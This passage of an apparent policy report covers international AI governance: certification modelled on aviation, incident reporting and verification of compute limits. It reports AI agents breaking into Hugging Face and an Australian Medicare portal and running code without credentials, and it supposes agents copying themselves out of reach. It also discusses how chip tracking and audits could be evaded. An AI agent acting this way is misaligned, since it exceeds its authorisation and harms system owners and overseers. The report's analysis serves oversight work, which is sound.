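3. The international body audits the state's laws and its regulator's work, and certifies the state if both are adequate.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They may also stop selling them AI chips and other specialised inputs.
5. The body can make these trade restrictions a condition of certification, so a state that keeps trading freely with outsiders loses its own certificate.

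The last step gives the scheme much of its force. An ordinary boycott tends to weaken as each participant looks for exceptions, but here a government that made an exception would lose access to everyone else's market. A developer would also gain little by moving to a country with lax rules, because it would lose its customers in the certified countries.

Another advantage of certifying states is that foreign inspectors need not see a company's weights or trade secrets. They would check whether the American regulator has the staff and legal power to examine OpenAI, and leave the examination to the Americans. But inspectors who look only at the regulator might miss a dangerous model that it had approved.

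### What happens to an airline when its government fails

Trager and colleagues borrow much of this from civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum safety standards, and each government certifies its own airlines. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, governments must recognise one another's certificates if they were issued under rules that meet those standards. ICAO's auditors check whether a government has adequate laws, qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing and supervising airlines. ICAO can't ground an aircraft, but it can publish a "significant safety concern" about a state, and other governments can act on it.

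Thailand went through this in 2015. ICAO auditors visited in January and found serious faults in how the Thai authorities certified airlines. By the end of March, Japan and South Korea had stopped Thai airlines from adding new flights, though existing services continued. The Thai authorities failed to correct the faults in time, and on 18 June ICAO published its concern. In December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which barred Thai airlines from starting new US services.

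NokScoot, a new budget airline based in Bangkok, had been counting on flights to Japan and South Korea. It had to look for other routes because its government was at fault, regardless of the condition of the airline's own aircraft. Thailand created a new aviation authority and required its airlines to recertify. ICAO withdrew its concern in October 2017, and NokScoot began flying to Tokyo in mid-2018.

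The case shows how pressure on companies can reach a government. Thai airlines had good reason to demand a better regulator, and they got one, but it took more than two years. An AI developer might release several generations of models in that time, so an AI body would need much shorter deadlines or a way to suspend new releases while a government fixes its system.

A state can pass an ICAO audit and still certify an unsafe aircraft. The United States was in good standing with ICAO when its regulator approved the Boeing 737 MAX, after delegating much of the checking to Boeing. Other countries largely relied on that approval, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The risk is greater when a regulator depends on the manufacturer's own data, and AI testers often depend on developers' data in the same way.

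Aviation regulators also have a clear standard to enforce. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* explains that the European standard permits less than one catastrophic failure in 114,000 years of continuous flight, which is about one in a billion flight hours. European regulators check the manufacturer's evidence, and their pilots take part in test flights before an aircraft enters service. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable failure rate for a frontier model. Without one, an international body could check that a test took place but would struggle to say how safe a model must be.

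### If the United States or China stays out

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) has 193 member states, and the United States helped found it. But a certification scheme for AI might have to begin without the United States, China or both.

Without both, it would be weak. The certified states would have about a tenth of the computing power in the world's known AI clusters, and a full import ban would deprive their own hospitals, banks and programmers of the best models. The ban would also be nearly impossible to apply to ordinary goods, because inspectors could not tell whether an uncertified model had helped to design a shirt or a piece of accounting software. In practice, members could ban only direct access to the models, and people could still download public weights.

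They would have some leverage over inputs. The Netherlands, which signed the Paris Declaration, is home to ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. But machines already in use would keep working, and the United States can influence where ASML sells new ones because they contain American technology. The United States could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory, and few small states would risk such tariffs over a certificate.

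If the United States joined and China did not, the scheme would cover most of the known computing power and the designers of the leading AI chips. Chinese developers would lose access to many rich markets. Threatening to withhold chips would have limited effect, because the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. China could also respond by certifying countries through its own AI organisation, which would leave each bloc with its own definition of a safe model. A scheme with China but without the United States would leave out most of the developers it needed to influence.

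Aviation suggests a way to start with less than full membership. The United States began rating foreign aviation authorities on its own in 1992, and ICAO's compulsory audits followed in 1999. The EU is the most plausible large market to act first on AI, although developers can respond by holding products back. In 2024, Meta declined to release some of its new models in Europe, citing uncertainty about regulation there.

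A bloc could also deal directly with a developer whose home government refuses to join. From 2009 the EU barred all Kazakh airlines except Air Astana, which it let keep flying under restrictions because it trusted the airline more than the Kazakh authorities. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the Paris Declaration although the US government did not, so some American developers might accept outside certification in return for access to the European market.

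This is probably the best substitute available, but it would apply only to models a company wants to sell. If a developer kept its most capable system for internal research, foreign testers would have no product to exclude. The home government would still be the only one with the legal power to make the developer give testers access.

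## How incidents are reported and crises handled

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so testing alone will not protect other countries from frontier AI. Governments also need to warn each other when a system causes harm across a border, and to act together if one of them cannot contain it. Nuclear safety and public health have had international rules of this kind for decades. AI has some regional and state reporting laws, a few voluntary pledges and an unfinished channel between the United States and China.

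### Six steps, and who would take them today

Suppose an AI agent running on an American developer's servers starts hacking into hospital computer systems in several countries. Someone has to notice (detection), judge how serious it is (classification), warn the governments affected (notification), check the warning (confirmation), bring states together (convening) and limit the damage (joint response).

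| Step | Who would act today | Under what duty |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | The developer or the hospitals' security staff | EU law requires providers of the most capable models to track serious incidents. Elsewhere it is mostly self-interest |
| Classification | The developer | Each reporting law has its own definition of an incident, and there is no common scale |
| Notification | The developer tells the hospitals and perhaps its own regulator | EU and Californian law require reports to their own authorities. No AI treaty requires one government to warn another |
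| Confirmation | The cyber agency of each affected country | A foreign developer usually has no duty to hand over its records |
| Convening | Any UN member state can go to the Security Council | The UN Charter gives states a right to do this, not a duty |
| Joint response | The developer, its cloud provider and national response teams | Mostly voluntary cooperation |

California gives developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by following a code of practice, which gives them two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Neither law requires the regulator to pass these reports on to countries elsewhere, such as Australia or Kenya. The signatories of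 the Paris Declaration promised to share early warnings on a voluntary basis.

General international law may fill part of the gap. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that Albania should have warned British warships about mines in its waters. A government that knows an AI system on its territory is attacking another country could have a similar duty to warn it. But the Court's reasoning depended on Albania knowing about the mines, and a government knows little about a developer's AI agents unless the developer tells it.

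A common scale would help classify incidents, as long as nobody waited for a final score before giving a warning. Nuclear regulators rate accidents from 1 to 7. Japan first rated the Fukushima accident of March 2011 at 4, then at 5, and a month later at 7.

The UN could build a notification system for AI incidents on the directory of diplomatic and technical contacts it has kept for cyber incidents since 2024. More than 100 states have joined the directory, and the UN sends the contacts test messages to see who replies. Adding AI incidents to the contacts' duties would take few extra resources. The UN can also convene states quickly. The Security Council can meet within hours, and the General Assembly can hold an emergency session within 24 hours if nine Council members or a majority of member states ask for one.

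If the agent runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can shut it down. If it has copied itself elsewhere, or someone built it from a model with public weights, companies and officials in many countries would have to find and stop the copies. Some poorer countries have no team to do this.

### The nuclear and health rules

In 1986, governments wrote one convention on reporting nuclear accidents and another on helping each other after them. The International Health Regulations, revised in 2005 and binding on 196 parties, serve a similar purpose for disease through the World Health Organization (WHO).

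| | Nuclear conventions of 1986 | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a warning | An accident that releases or may release radioactive material across a border, at a level that could matter for another state's safety | Any case of four listed diseases, or an event that meets at least two of four criteria |
| Deadline | "Forthwith", with no number of hours | Assessment within 48 hours, then notification within 24 hours |
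| Who must warn | The state responsible for the facility or activity | The state where the event occurs |
| Who receives the warning | The IAEA and the states that the accident may affect | WHO, which informs other states |
| Contact points | On duty at all times | On duty at all times |
| Help | A state may ask for it, and others must promptly say whether they can give it | WHO offers it, and the state may decline |

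The two health deadlines run one after the other. A national authority must be able to assess a report of an urgent event within 48 hours. The authority asks whether the event has a serious impact on public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread internationally, and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If at least two answers are yes, the state has another 24 hours to notify WHO. Up to three days can therefore pass between the first report and the notification. The state must notify WHO of smallpox, wild polio, SARS and human cases of a new type of influenza whatever the answers.

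WHO can act on a rumour from the press or another country without waiting for the government concerned to report it. It can ask that government to verify the rumour, and the government must give at least a first reply within 24 hours. If the government turns down WHO's offer of help, WHO may share what it knows with other governments when the danger justifies it. A system for reporting AI incidents badly needs similar powers, because a developer and its home government could both prefer to stay silent.

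States have not always reported nuclear accidents promptly. The Soviet Union announced the Chernobyl accident almost three days after the explosion, and only after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. The notification convention was meant to prevent a repeat. But in autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium, and no state admitted to being its source. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals and considered the Mayak nuclear complex the most likely source, but Russia denied this.

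China had cases of SARS in November 2002 and reported the outbreak to WHO in February 2003. The health regulations of the time covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had no duty to report it sooner, and SARS became a main reason for revising them. The revised rules require countries to reply to WHO's verification requests within one day, but when WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 to verify reports of pneumonia in Wuhan, Chinese officials supplied information on 3 January. Ebola was spreading in Guinea from December 2013, but doctors did not identify it until March 2014. The deadline for reporting an event starts only once a country has assessed it, so it could not shorten this delay.

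Neither system fines a state for reporting late, and reporting promptly can hurt a state's economy. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had restricted flights from southern Africa. A government might similarly fear that reporting an AI incident would lead other countries to restrict its AI exports. States could reduce that fear by agreeing not to restrict a developer's products merely because it had reported an incident, though they would want to keep the right to restrict dangerous products.

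### The Medicare portal incident

These rules can be tested against the real dates of an Australian case. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent first failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and opened public and non-public files there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an email in which OpenAI told the agency that runs the portal that the agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without an account or password. The agent read parts of program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

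Documents that the Australian government released in November give the times in Australian Eastern Standard Time. They date the intrusion to 19 June, although it was still 18 June in San Francisco.

| Date | Event | Days since the intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
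| 11 September | Agency staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* uses the widely reported figure of 84 days, which runs from the American date of the intrusion to the Australian date of the email. In a single time zone, the gap was 83 days. The difference matters little here, but a rule with deadlines in hours would have to specify a time zone.

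A rule like the health regulations would have put the duty to report on Australia, where the event occurred, but Australia knew nothing about it. An AI rule would have to follow the nuclear convention and put the duty on the state responsible for the source, in this case the United States. It would also need an American law requiring OpenAI to report immediately to an official contact point.

With those changes, OpenAI would have told the American contact point by 12 August. The United States would have finished its assessment by 14 August and warned Australia by 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI's email. The warning would also have gone to an official on duty, whereas the email went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. Australia's cyber intelligence agency would therefore have heard 31 days sooner than it did. During that month the flaw stayed open, and someone with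 worse intentions could have found it.

Depending on its wording, the rule might not have applied to this incident. Services Australia rated the impact as "low", so a test based on serious harm would probably have excluded it. The health regulations' test would have covered it because it was unusual and had already crossed a border. Tom's Hardware reports that it was believed to be the first known breach of a government system by rogue AI agents. Governments have good reason to hear about such incidents because they show what an agent can do, even when they cause little damage.

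No such rule would have shortened the first 54 days, about two-thirds of the delay, because neither the agency nor OpenAI had yet noticed the intrusion. OpenAI found it only when it reviewed old test runs. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that the company had delayed its warning to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI was then spending more than US$500,000 a day to check about 50 petabytes of records for similar cases.

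Worse, a deadline that starts when a developer learns of an incident gives developers a reason not to look for incidents. The rule would therefore also need to require developers to monitor agents while they run and keep the records. Monitoring would also let developers stop an agent early. OpenAI's Kwon has since promised extra monitoring while new models are in training and immediate notice to anyone affected, and he supported compulsory reporting, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

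The agency's response suggests that deadlines alone are not enough. After reading the email, its staff took four days, including a weekend, to confirm the flaw, twice as long as the health regulations allow for an assessment. Such delays were not unusual for the agency. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that government auditors found 71% of the agency's notifiable data breaches were reported to the privacy regulator 50 or more days after the agency learned of them. Australian law gave it 30 days to assess each one.

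If every developer's home government passed on every case, contact points could also receive too many reports and might miss the important ones. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. Sending a short notice for minor incidents and calling immediately about serious ones would keep the load manageable. Australia is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, and could introduce it without waiting for a treaty. But if each country wrote its own rule, a developer whose agents had reached 40 countries could face 40 different deadlines, and would probably attend first to its largest markets.

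### The channel between the United States and China

An intrusion like the one in Australia would be more dangerous between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, because the victim might mistake it for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that the intrusion was not deliberate.

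On 20 September 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he had proposed to China a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Business Standard's *US proposes AI incident alert system in talks with China* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington that week, and each government then published its own account of what they had agreed. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

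| | White House, 25 September | Chinese State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| The talks | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence Dialogue | The two sides agreed on the "establishment" of an AI Dialogue |
| Their subject | Risks and benefits of "SI" | Risks and benefits of "AI" |
| Next exchange | "By November 2026" | "In November 2026" |
| The channel | Agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | Agreed to establish one for "AI incidents" |

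The texts agree on almost everything except the name. The White House said that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence", but the Chinese text kept "AI". The American government uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the difference may not change what the channel covers, though matching terms would be legally safer. More importantly, both governments agreed to set up a channel, but neither said that one already existed. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) noted that the White House did not say what would count as an incident. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) added that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

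Officials were supposed to settle the details at an Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Trump, Xi to discuss AI safety* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on the second day. The main news concerned weapons. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent announced the agreement the next day. He said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved. China's official account was broader and vaguer, with Xi telling Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control, according to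 Rediff (2026).

No written statement from the Shenzhen meeting contains the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has said which operations are "major" or what the person involved would have to do, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. In Lima in 2024, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put that in writing. The Shenzhen understanding extends beyond nuclear weapons, but it commits the two sides to less.

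The announcements from Shenzhen did not advance the channel beyond where it stood in September. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account promised more cooperation on AI, but that neither side announced a major breakthrough. Trump and Xi may return to the subject at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The White House AI task force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, met American developers in early December, and they agreed to have internal monitoring teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026). Those teams could provide early warnings for the channel if someone in Washington were responsible for passing them on.

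A narrow definition of an incident would be a good start. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon and could create a risk of nuclear war. A similar agreement on AI could cover any AI agent that enters the other country's government, military or essential systems without permission, even if it does no damage. It could leave out stolen models and market crashes, which raise harder questions about secrecy and blame.

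A crisis channel between political leaders could fail because one side might refuse to answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. Technical staff on permanent duty could exchange facts even while their leaders were not speaking, although they might need permission to say anything useful.

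The message also has to be believable. A government that had attacked deliberately would also say it was an accident, so the sender would have to add details that the other side could check, such as the addresses the agent had used, the times at which it was active and proof that it had stopped. Supplying these details would reveal something about the systems of the sender's developers, which both countries guard closely.

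American developers have disclosed several of their own incidents, but Chinese laboratories are "scared of revealing things that might hurt their reputation", Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the news agency AFP (via Khaleej Times). In October researchers reported that AI agents linked to the Chinese company Tencent had sought information from a map app. Tencent blamed unintended behaviour during tests of other companies' models and denied deliberate targeting. Washington would be reluctant to keep warning Beijing about American incidents if it heard nothing in return.

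Regular meetings would help the channel survive periods of tension. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue with a narrow scope, drawing on the two countries' consultations about military encounters at sea. Those consultations are a useful model but not a very reliable one, since China cancelled them in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and resumed them only in 2024. The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not continue after the change of American president, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*.

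### Meeting before anything has gone wrong

States could also agree to meet when a model crosses a capability threshold, without waiting for an incident. If a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, for example, governments would have good reason to talk before anyone used it that way.

At present the developer would usually be the first to measure whether a system has crossed a threshold, and a safety institute might repeat the test. Nobody is responsible for declaring on behalf of other states that a threshold has been crossed. Each candidate for that role has a weakness. The developer might have to delay its product, its home government might want to protect a lead over rivals, and an international official would rely on data from both.

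Tests also make mistakes. Suppose that institutes test 20 models a year, all of them below the threshold, and that each test has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a crossing. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If a second, independent team has to confirm each result, that falls to about 5%. But confirmation also makes it easier to miss a real crossing. If each team would catch 80% of real crossings, both would catch only 64%. (Real teams share methods and data, so a second test would help less with false alarms than these figures suggest.)

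In June 2009 WHO declared a pandemic of swine flu that turned out milder than many had feared, and European parliamentarians accused it of exaggeration. It did not declare the Ebola outbreak in West Africa an emergency until August 2014, after nearly 1,000 people had died. The earlier criticism may have made officials more cautious about declaring emergencies, and a false alarm over AI might well have the same effect.

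Two levels of response would make both errors less harmful. Technical experts could meet privately within a few days of a single positive test, and ministers would meet only if a second team confirmed the result. The experts would waste some time on false alarms, but that seems acceptable.

Failure to report is harder to deal with. A developer can decline to run a test, and its government can classify the result. The parties could adopt a power like WHO's to ask about rumours, and treat a failure to reply within a set time as grounds for a meeting. A government could abuse this power. In 2022 Russia used the consultation procedure of the Biological Weapons Convention to accuse the United States and Ukraine of running weapons laboratories, and the meeting ended without agreement. Requiring several states to support a request would discourage abuse, but might also stop a small country from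 being heard.

A trigger based on computing power is harder to dispute. EU law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives the provider two weeks to notify the European Commission. A developer can calculate the figure before training begins, so it has little excuse for missing the deadline. However, computing power is a rough guide to danger. Some large models would trigger needless meetings, and a smaller one could become dangerous later if someone gave it better tools.

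Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the two countries should discuss red lines and limits on releases only after a gradual process has restored some trust. That is sensible advice for a threshold that stops a developer from releasing its model, but a threshold that only requires governments to meet needs much less trust, and the meetings might help build trust.

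## How compliance with an agreement could be verified

Governments can agree to meet about a dangerous model even if they don't trust one another much. But neither the United States nor China is likely to limit what its developers may build unless it can check that the other is doing the same.

### Why proposals count computing power

Inspectors need something they can count, such as the chips that provide compute. Chips take up space, draw power and are made in a handful of factories. The other two inputs to frontier models, data and algorithms, are information that anyone can copy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, therefore considers compute the easiest of the three to control. Test scores are a poor choice for verification because they vary with the method and a developer can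 keep a model away from testers.

A compute limit usually caps the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the elementary calculations a chip performs, in one training run. Suppose a treaty banned runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, but chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40% of that rate.

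- One chip delivers 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds, or about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day.
- The run therefore takes about 2.9 million chip-days.
- About 29,000 chips could finish it in 100 days.
- At 1.4 kilowatts each, including servers and cooling, they would draw roughly 40 megawatts (MW), as much as 30,000 American homes.

A developer willing to take a whole year would need only 7,900 chips and 11 MW.

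A lower limit on training compute would be far harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find smaller training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI hardware. Four of them would ban training above a specified compute level, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. On the assumptions above, a 100-day run at the lowest level needs about 290 chips and 0.4 MW, while one at the highest needs 290,000 chips and 400 MW.

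Any fixed limit also goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the capability that took 29,000 chips takes about 3,200 chips and 4.5 MW two years later. Published estimates of the rate vary. OpenAI's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) covered image recognition, and Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) gave an estimate with a wide margin of error. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in a 2025 essay that the rate was about fourfold a year.

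| Estimate | Time for the compute needed to halve | Chips for the same 100-day run after two years | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, image recognition | 16 months | 10,200 | 14 MW |
| Epoch AI, slow end | 14 months | 8,800 | 12 MW |
| Epoch AI, central estimate | 8 months | 3,600 | 5 MW |
| Threefold a year | 7.6 months | 3,200 | 4.5 MW |
| Amodei | 6 months | 1,800 | 2.5 MW |
| Epoch AI, fast end | 5 months | 1,000 | 1.5 MW |

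After only two years, the slowest and fastest estimates differ by a factor of ten. All of them leave out chip improvements, which would shrink the cluster further. METR's finding that AI has accelerated progress at Anthropic makes the faster estimates somewhat more plausible. The parties could lower the limit every year to keep covering the same capability, but each reduction would bring more owners and smaller buildings under the rules.

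### Registering the chips

Inspectors would start with a register of who owns which chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022, set out an early and detailed design. A group of governments would count AI chips as they left the factory and track each one by serial number through packaging, sale and resale. If a chip went missing, its last recorded holder would have to explain where it went.

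The supply chain is narrow enough to make this feasible. Besides ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines, Koopmanschap and Barten point to TSMC in Taiwan, which fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, and to the three firms that make the fast memory AI chips need. The governments of the countries where these companies are based would have to cooperate, and China would have to open its chip factories to the other governments.

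Chips already in use are harder to register. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest, but that around a million chips might stay unaccounted for. A million chips could simultaneously carry out more than 30 runs like the one in the example.

Smuggling adds to the problem. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The interview covers research at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) that compared five kinds of method for locating a chip. Only sending an inspector and timing a signal met the study's criteria. To time a signal, a trusted server contacts the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical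 fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes ten milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 1,000 kilometres away.

In CSET's simulations of more than ten million scenarios, physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals did. But the chip has to prove its identity with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify this as the main security problem. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that favours strict limits on AI.

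The US Congress is considering a Chip Security Act that would make chipmakers track their advanced processors. The industry's trade association called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Bill Foster, a congressman co-sponsoring the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could comply, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this, but it has since said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its own tracking tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips, as CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports.

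These measures would provide some of the technology a treaty needs, but their purpose is to let the US government locate exported American chips. A treaty register would also have to give the Chinese government information about chips inside the United States.

### Finding data centres

A register can miss chips, so inspectors would also search for buildings that might hold them. They can do this by satellite without anyone's permission. Large data centres stand out because of their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large chillers that buildings of that size rarely have.

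Smaller sites look ordinary. The cooling units at a 1,000-chip site resemble those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In the study that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a satellite image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. The study was small and used public images, so intelligence agencies may well do better, but it did not test deliberate concealment. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a determined state might hide a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

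At 40 MW, the run in the example is large enough for satellites to detect reliably if nobody tries to hide it. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, an equivalent run would need less than 10 MW after about 15 months. The other estimates range from 10 to 32 months. A developer might also divide a run among several sites, each too small to attract attention.

Electricity records can help, since a data centre draws power steadily day and night, but the utilities and the host government would have to share them. The records are also less useful for smaller sites. Perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres in the world draw more than 10 MW, while 10,000 to 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres.

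### Sending inspectors

Inspectors could begin as soon as a government let them in. They would count the chips, install cameras and return to check whether any chips had been removed. In Shavit's design, they would also check serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read a log stored on each chip. A company that did not want foreigners in its data centre could send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site.

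Inspectors would need to examine only a random sample of chips. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and 29,000 of them were used in a banned run. Each randomly chosen chip has a 97.1% chance of not having been used in the run, so a sample of 79 has a 10% chance of missing the run (0.971⁷⁹ ≈ 0.1) and a 90% chance of catching it. If a banned run two years later needs only 3,200 chips, inspectors would have to examine about 720 for the same chance of catching it.

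The number of inspections needed to detect large training runs looks manageable. Shavit calculated that catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end, among ten million fast chips worldwide, would take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 a year, this would require 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. These inspections would guarantee detection only of runs at least twice the size of the limit, and the calculation assumes that chips keep reliable logs, which they don't yet do.

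Political consent to inspections could be harder to obtain than the staff to carry them out. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that in early 1963, during talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests, the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. They settled for banning tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and did not ban underground tests. An AI agreement without inspectors would similarly cover only what outsiders can detect, which includes very little of what chips are doing.

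### Confirming what a cluster was used for

A data centre can use the same chips to answer customers' questions one day and train a banned model the next, so even a complete register would not show how the chips had been used.

Under Shavit's proposal, software built into each chip would pause it at random moments and record a hash of the model weights in its memory, a short code that cannot be turned back into the weights. The developer would keep a full record of every training run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions. Inspectors would pick a hash, ask for the matching record and rerun short stretches of the training to check whether it produced those weights. A genuine record would also show how much compute the run had used. Researchers have fooled earlier tests of this type, and Shavit left a secure version as an open problem.

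Inspectors can also account for chip time the way financial auditors account for money. Over 100 days, a data centre with 100,000 chips has 10 million chip-days to account for. If a banned training run needs 2.9 million, inspectors can rule it out once they have confirmed that more than 7.1 million chip-days went to permitted work. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing for such audits. They concede that a basic version would not withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

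An error of 6% would leave 600,000 chip-days unexplained in that data centre, too few for the banned run. If efficiency tripled each year, the run would need only about 320,000 chip-days two years later and would fit within the error. A company with a million chips could already hide two runs of today's size within the same percentage error. Audits of the largest developers would therefore need to be the most accurate.

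Sensors could check a company's log against the electricity its chips draw. Scher and Thiergart doubted in 2024 that power readings could distinguish training from other work when a state was trying to deceive. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, offers some evidence that they can. The experiment used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU, the usual type of AI chip. A program trained only on permitted work raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 episodes in which prohibited training alternated with permitted work, usually taking no more than about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

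At that rate, separate monitors on 29,000 chips would raise about 3,300 false alarms an hour, so a real system would have to combine many readings before anyone acted. The method also depends on a recording of permitted work. Inspectors would have to supervise that recording, because if the operator can corrupt it, the monitor may fail without warning.

Traffic between chips can also help show whether they are being used for training. Chips that train a model together constantly exchange updates, which can reach two terabytes at a time for a model with a trillion weights. A long written answer takes up only a few kilobytes. Scher and Thiergart suggest fast connections within groups of perhaps 128 chips and very slow ones between groups, so that the groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently train a large model together. Existing equipment would need only minor changes, though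 better methods of training over slow connections would weaken the restriction. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all of a cluster's traffic, but leaves open how to decide whether the declared work complies with the rules.

Cryptography can already prove which model produced a particular answer. Anthropic and its partners released a prototype, FlashProve, in November 2026. Proving an answer with it takes about 72 to 94 times as much computing per chip as answering normally, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Proving every answer would therefore take far too much computing, but proving one in a thousand at random would add only 7% to 9%. Inspectors could then tell whether a company was serving the model they had tested, but not what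 its other chips were training.

Because each method has gaps, the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) recommends six largely independent layers: features built into chips, network monitors, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence. If each layer caught only half of all violations and their failures were unrelated, the six together would miss one in 64. In practice, a state could undermine several layers at once, for example by frightening its engineers out of both whistleblowing and speaking openly in interviews.

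| Method | Maturity in late 2026 | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|
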